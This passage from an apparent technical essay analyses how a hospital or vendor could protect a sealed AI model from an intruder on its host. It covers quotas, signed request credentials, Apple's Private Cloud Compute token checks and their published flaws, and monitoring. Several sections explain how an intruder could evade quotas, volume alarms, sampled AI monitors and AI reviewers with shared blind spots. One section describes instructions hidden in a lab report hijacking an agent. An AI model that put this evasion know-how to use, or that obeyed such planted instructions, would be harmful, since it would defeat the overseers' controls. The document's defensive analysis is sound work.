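The vendor could avoid relying on the clock by issuing a signed, numbered voucher each day for 50 million tokens. The permanent counter would store the number of the last voucher accepted, and the enclave would accept only a voucher with a higher number. The vendor could also cut off a compromised host by issuing no more vouchers. However, the doctors would lose access to the model if the vendor's service failed for longer than the hospital's remaining allowance lasted.

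Each captured device has its own allowance, so N devices yield up to N × (b + rT) tokens. A developer with 500 devices, each limited to 50 million tokens a day, would have a combined quota of 25 billion a day. An intruder who controlled all of them could collect a dataset the size of MiniMax's in just over a day. A single machine might also run two copies of the enclave, each with its own full bucket, unless the key service ties the decryption key to one permanent counter. With vouchers, the vendor can set a total for the whole fleet and divide it among the devices, but that total must still cover all legitimate work.

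### Taking the doctors' place

A quota has to leave room for busy days. If the hospital normally uses 40 million of its 50 million daily tokens, an intruder can take the other 10 million without disrupting the hospital's work. At that rate, collecting a dataset the size of DeepSeek's takes 30 days, and collecting one the size of Moonshot's takes almost two years.

The intruder can get more by replacing the doctors' prompts with others. The enclave's token count stays the same, so the quota doesn't stop this. Substitution is the hardest problem for any quota, and it gets worse as legitimate use grows. A commercial server busy day and night might need a quota of a billion tokens a day. An intruder who replaced 5 percent of its traffic would get 50 million, as much as the hospital's entire quota.

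Doctors would complain if many of their questions went unanswered. But in the simpler arrangement, where the host handles prompts unencrypted, the intruder could use the sealed model while sending the doctors' questions to a free model and returning its answers. The doctors might notice only that the model seemed a little worse than usual.

The count comparison suggested after the DigiNotar case would miss this. The doctors' devices might record sending 10,000 prompts and the enclave might record answering 10,000, but the prompts wouldn't be the same. The devices should instead count only answers that carry a valid enclave signature covering both the prompt and the answer. An answer from the free model would have no such signature, and the intruder couldn't reuse one made for a different prompt. Replaced prompts would then show up as missing answers.

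This would expose the intruder but wouldn't prevent the first replacements. To reserve the quota for doctors, the enclave has to recognize their requests by their credentials, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to do for its users.

### Alarms and their errors

An owner can also watch for unusual volume. Suppose the hospital's daily total is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 million tokens and a standard deviation of 4 million. An alarm set at 48 million would go off on about eight days a year without any intruder. If an intruder added 2 million tokens a day, it would go off on about 24 days a year, and staff who had already seen several false alarms might ignore it.

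Averaging over a month works better, because random variation mostly cancels out while the intruder's 2 million a day does not. The monthly average would normally vary by only about 0.7 million, so the increase would stand out. But 5 percent growth in the doctors' own use over a month would look the same. Volume alarms also miss an intruder who replaces prompts instead of adding them.

The content of traffic is another clue, if people or monitors read enough of it. Anthropic uses AI models to look for misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. In February 2026 these monitors raised about 10,000 flags a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher read around 20 transcripts. In one test, the main monitor caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the monitors covered some kinds of internal traffic completely but sampled others at only 0.2 or 0.02 percent.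 An outside tester from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Sampling catches bulk copying far more reliably than brief use. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, a monitor would read about 300 exchanges from a campaign the size of DeepSeek's. An intruder who sent 1,000 prompts would have a 14 percent chance of having none of them read, or 82 percent at a rate of 0.02 percent. Someone who needed only ten prompts would almost certainly escape notice at either rate.

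A monitor inside the hospital's enclave could read everything, but most of its alarms could be false. If it caught 91 percent of an intruder's prompts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the doctors', it would raise about 250 false alarms a day across 25,000 exchanges. An intruder who sent 100 prompts in a day would add 91 correct alarms, so nearly three-quarters of the total would be false. Staff would have to read hundreds of confidential medical questions a day to find the intruder's prompts.

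They could learn a lot from the number of flags alone. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the daily count of false alarms would usually stay between about 220 and 280, so a jump to 341 flags would be a clear warning. The enclave could report the count without revealing any prompt. But an intruder who sent only five prompts, or who asked the same kinds of questions as the doctors, wouldn't push the count outside its normal range.

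## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: deciding who may send a request

An enclave can reserve its quota for a hospital's doctors only if it can distinguish their requests from an intruder's. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a very large service running since 2024, has some of the parts needed to do this. It answers requests, such as summarizing an email, that need a bigger AI model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple designed it so that even its own staff could not read those requests. Because PCC is free to users and expensive to run, Apple also had to limit who could send requests and how many.

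### From the phone to the sealed server

PCC runs on servers that Apple calls nodes. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a node has no remote login, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and it deletes a user's data after sending the answer. Apple records digests of the software in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit, and it publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. A phone checks each node's attestation against the log and sends data only to nodes running software recorded there.

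The phone encrypts the prompt, model choice and settings so that only a small group of approved nodes can read them. The request goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple, to Apple's gateway. The gateway passes requests to the nodes but has no key to decrypt them. The gateway corresponds to the hospital's host, and an intruder who wanted to use Apple's models would try to control it.

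In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres to run new models it had developed with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system and a separate protected machine that holds the keys. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

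The seal has had at least one serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that a Sentry researcher received $150,000 for finding a path traversal in PCC, a type of flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

### A credential that hides its owner

A device first proves to Apple's identity service that it is eligible for Private Cloud Compute and gets a long-lived token. It exchanges this token for batches of one-time tokens at a second service, which limits how many it hands out. The device then attaches a one-time token to each request.

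Apple does not want to be able to trace a request to the person who sent it, so it signs the tokens without seeing them. The method is called a blind signature. In a toy version, the service has a public key, consisting of the numbers 3 and 33, and a secret key, 7. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. To get a signature on the token 4, the phone and the service take these steps:

1. The phone picks a random number, 2, raises it to the public power 3, and multiplies the result by the token. That gives 8 × 4 = 32, which it sends to the service.
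2. The service raises 32 to its secret power, 7. The remainder happens to be 32 again, and the service sends it back.
3. The phone divides by its random number and gets 16, the signature on 4.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

The service has seen neither 4 nor 16, so it can't link them to the phone when they arrive later with a request. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the secret key impractical to work out. A valid token proves that some eligible device obtained it, but not that the same device is now using it.

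### The check at the gateway

The gateway checks the one-time token. The long-lived token travels inside the encrypted request, and only the node can read it. In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found code in the node's published software that verifies the long-lived token, but a setting that is off by default determines whether a failed check stops the request.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the live service by altering tokens on their own devices. Requests failed when they replaced the whole long-lived token with zeros, but succeeded when they replaced only its signature. Requests also succeeded when they combined one Mac's long-lived token with another's one-time tokens, although Apple's documentation described a check that the two belonged together. The service accepted the same one-time token between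 two and five times.

These gaps are of little use to an outsider, because the gateway still requires a valid one-time token. An intruder who controlled the gateway could skip that check, encrypt a prompt for a node, as any program can, and attach a long-lived token with a made-up signature. The two fields that the node did check are the same in many devices' tokens, so the intruder could copy them from any Mac. Based on these tests, the node would probably answer.

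Nobody has published an attempt to do this from the gateway, and Apple may have checks between the gateway and the nodes that neither team could see. The tests also came before Private Cloud Compute expanded to Google's data centres. But when Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation and did not change the checks.

Apple's choice is reasonable given its aim, since an invented request contains no user's data. It also follows common practice. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a similar service on standard hardware, describes a typical arrangement in which a gateway reads each request's metadata and routes the request, while separate machines handle the text.

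If Apple turned on the stricter setting, an intruder at the gateway would need a genuine long-lived token, but could get one by buying a Mac. The node would therefore also have to check the one-time tokens and record which ones had been used. It already seems to receive the data it needs for this, including a random value that links each one-time token to its long-lived token. Dittmar and colleagues consider this link a privacy weakness because the node could use it to group one person's requests, but the node could also use it to enforce that person's limit.

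### Moving the check inside the seal

A hospital doesn't need to hide its doctors' identities from itself, so it can use a simpler and stronger design. Each doctor's device creates a signing key in its security chip. The hospital's issuing office signs a certificate for that key, listing what the device may request, its daily quota and an expiry date. The enclave holds the office's public key, and the attestation has to cover that key. Otherwise, an intruder could restart the enclave with a different key and issue certificates to anyone.

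A request then goes through seven steps:

1. The device checks the enclave's attestation and takes the enclave's temporary public key from it.
2. The device combines the prompt with a request number, which goes up by one each time, and a temporary public key for the answer. It signs all three, then encrypts everything for the enclave.
3. The host passes the encrypted request to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts it, checks the certificate and signature, and rejects any number that the device has already used.
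5. The enclave reserves enough of the device's quota for the longest answer it allows, or refuses the request if too little remains.
6. The enclave runs the model and sends a numbered, signed entry to a log on another machine. The entry contains the device's name and the number of tokens, but none of the text.
7. After receiving a signed receipt from the log, the enclave encrypts the answer so that only that device can read it.

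Log entries also travel through the host, where an intruder could discard them and leave the hospital with gaps like those in DigiNotar's logs. The receipt is necessary so that discarding an entry also blocks the answer.

An intruder on the host can still delay or drop messages and see their timing and length. But the intruder can't forge a doctor's signature, so they can't originate a request, and they can't read the answers to genuine ones. Resending an old request fails because the enclave has recorded its number. A restart erases these records, but the enclave also creates a new temporary key, so it can no longer decrypt the old requests. The quota counts must survive a restart, so they rely on the permanent counter described earlier.

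Individual quotas also limit the overnight conversation that a hospital-wide quota could not prevent. If 50 million tokens a day were split evenly among 1,000 devices, each would get 50,000, and the conversation would use up 29 devices' allowances. If the hospital gave every doctor five times that to allow for busy days, the intruder would still need six devices.

The enclave should check what a device requests as well as who owns it. Apple offers PCC for fixed tasks and has no public chatbot built on it. Dittmar and colleagues built one by turning off security features on a Mac and choosing the model and settings themselves. They tested it with standard questions, using tokens from several devices in their lab. A certificate limited to certain tasks would not have helped much if the enclave had relied on the device's own description of the task. For a summarization task, the enclave would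 have to supply the fixed instructions itself and accept only the text to summarize.

### Stolen credentials and the office that issues them

If the host can't create requests, an intruder needs a doctor's credentials. Zhou and colleagues showed that Apple's credentials were easy to steal. A program without administrator rights could copy both kinds of token from a Mac if the user clicked "Allow" on a fairly obscure prompt. After the team used up another Mac's allowance and Apple blocked it, the stolen tokens restored its access immediately. When the team used up the victim's allowance too, the victim's Mac reported only that the service was currently unavailable.

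Apple has since moved the long-lived token to storage that only programs it has approved can read. Zhou and colleagues consider this a partial fix because an attacker could still find the tokens in memory. Apple told them it was working on further patches. They conclude more broadly that a service must tie each token cryptographically to its rightful user.

The signing key in the stronger design does this, and malware cannot copy it from the security chip. But malware on a doctor's device can use the chip to sign, just as Adobe's intruders used the HSM. The device could require a touch of the fingerprint sensor for each prompt, which would be a small burden at 25 prompts a day. Malware could still replace the prompt before the touch, and the doctor, like Bybit's signers, would not know what the touch had approved. The intruder would get at most one answer per touch, and the doctor would notice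 that the expected answer never arrived.

The issuer is a more valuable target, because whoever controls it can create new devices, each with its own quota. In Cloudflare's description of Privacy Pass, the token scheme Apple adapted, an attester checks the client and a separate issuer signs its tokens. An attacker who deceives the attester can therefore get tokens without breaking into the issuer.

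Even an issuer that works correctly can allow too many requests. Dittmar and colleagues obtained six long-lived tokens in a row from one device, each good for about 1,000 requests a day. At that rate, 25 Macs could send 150,000 requests in a day, as many as Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek by February 2026. A second limit, which disables a token for one to two months, would probably stop some of these requests. The team once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests in a day.

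The Mythos group used a contractor's genuine credentials, so a check inside the seal would have stopped the group only if the certificate had excluded that model. The design does not protect against a legitimate customer who distils the model.

Organizations issue credentials rarely enough for people to supervise the process. A hospital might add five devices a day, so it could require two employees, using separate machines, to approve each one. The enclave could accept at most 20 new certificates a day and check that each one appears in a log that the issuing office cannot edit. Someone in the personnel department could then compare the log with the staff list.

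### Keeping the key service offline

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping the key service offline and connecting it, automatically or by hand, only to load the weights. If the hospital loads the model once a week and loading takes 20 minutes, an attacker can reach the key service only 0.2 percent of the time.

This makes it much harder to steal the weights through a hijacked administrator account, but it doesn't control prompts once the model has loaded.

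The two controls cover almost entirely different actions:

| What an intruder on the host tries | Key service offline | Requests checked inside the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model on a second approved machine | Blocked | No effect |
| Restart the model | Blocked until someone connects the service | No effect |
| Send prompts to a running model | No effect | Blocked |
| Send prompts with a stolen device's key | No effect | Limited by that device's quota |

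If the service connects automatically, the protection is weaker, because an intruder can bring the service online by crashing the enclave. If someone has to connect it by hand, a server failure at night leaves the doctors without the model until a person with authority is available to do so. Keeping the key offline also doesn't let the owner stop a model that is already running, though the daily vouchers described earlier do.

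### Revocation, batches and caches

One processor core can verify thousands of signatures a second, far more than the hospital needs for its 25,000 prompts a day. Apple's users cannot revoke a stolen token, which expires only when Apple retires the key that signed it. Zhou and colleagues found that one-time tokens lasted about 12 hours and long-lived ones several days. A thief with a long-lived token can use up the victim's allowance, wait a day, and use it up again.

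The hospital could publish a list of revoked certificates, but an intruder on the host could keep the new list from reaching the enclave. So the enclave must require a list signed within, say, the past day, and stop answering if it doesn't get one. Alternatively, the issuing office could replace every certificate twice a day, so that a stolen one would soon expire. Either way, the doctors would lose access if the office's systems were down for too long. A hospital would probably want a longer time limit than a bank would, because losing access to the model might delay someone's treatment.

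Sharing the hardware also creates a risk. The program that runs hundreds of conversations at once on a server can see all of them, so a fault in that program could encrypt one doctor's answer for another doctor's device. Giving each conversation a server to itself would remove this risk but use only about 0.3 percent of the server's capacity.

Servers also save time by caching their work on text they have already processed. If all the doctors share one cache, someone with a single valid device can learn what others have asked. When the server responds unusually quickly to a prompt that begins with a certain patient's name, somebody has probably just asked about that patient. Giving each device its own cache would prevent this, and the devices could still share a cache for standard instructions that contain no secrets.

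Apple's nodes delete each request's data once they have answered, so a follow-up question has to include the earlier conversation, which the node has to read again. In a conversation of ten turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the nodes would read 55,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Reading a token takes much less computation than generating one, but a hospital that wanted equally strict privacy would still need more hardware to serve the same number of doctors.

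### Agents that hold credentials

A hospital might also give a credential to an AI agent that reviews laboratory results overnight. Nobody is there to touch a fingerprint sensor, and the agent needs a far larger quota than a doctor. If that quota were 5 million tokens a day, a thief who stole the credential could use as many tokens as a hundred doctors are allowed.

An attacker may not need to steal it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into an "unauthorized conduit" for exploring a network and spreading through it. If someone hides instructions in a laboratory report and the agent follows them, its requests will still carry valid signatures. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed, auditable permissions for agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing. Here, the certificate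 could allow only questions about laboratory results, with answers of at most 200 tokens. Reviewing 5,000 results would then use at most a million output tokens, and no answer would be long enough to contain a substantial program.

The hospital could also use AI agents as approvers, since they can review 25,000 prompts a day and people can't. But adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots, as models trained on similar data are likely to. Suppose three reviewers each miss 9 percent of an intruder's prompts. If their errors are independent, about 7 prompts in 10,000 get past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 4.5 percent do, which is over 60 times as many. The higher figure is the safer one to plan for.

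An attacker who can download one of the reviewing models, or a closely related one, can also try different wordings in private until one gets through, then use it repeatedly. Fixed rules, such as a limit of 200 tokens, are much less flexible but apply however a request is worded. AI reviewers are therefore most useful as an addition to quotas and narrow permissions, and the enclave should still require a person's approval for unusually large or sensitive requests.

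### Monitoring what nobody can read

The encryption that keeps an intruder from reading answers also keeps the hospital and the vendor from seeing misuse. A thief with a doctor's credentials could ask for attack code, and the log would show only an ordinary token count. Apple included the long-lived token in each request partly so that it could act against abuse later, but that token doesn't reveal what the user asked. Anthropic detected several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests over time, which is impossible if the server deletes each request as soon as it has answered.

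A monitor inside the enclave could read every prompt before it is deleted and keep only a score. For 1,000 devices, 30 days of daily scores at four bytes each would take 120 kilobytes. The hospital could then investigate a device whose score had been rising for two weeks, even if no single day looked alarming. But scores work only for behaviour that the monitor's designers thought to measure, and staff who received an alarm could not read the prompts that caused it.

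The enclave could save the exchanges it flags for review, encrypted so that two reviewers have to use their keys together to open one. Most of those exchanges would be innocent, and some would describe patients. A hospital already has rules about who may open a medical record and could apply them here. Apple could not let reviewers read users' exchanges without breaking its promise that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can ever see the data.

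Researchers can verify Apple's privacy claims because they can download the software that the nodes run. But if that software included a monitor, attackers could download it too and test their prompts against it. The vendor could keep the monitor's weights encrypted and publish only their digest, but then outsiders couldn't find out what the monitor flags. Doctors would have to take the vendor's word that it flagged intruders and not, for example, prompts that mentioned a competitor's drug.
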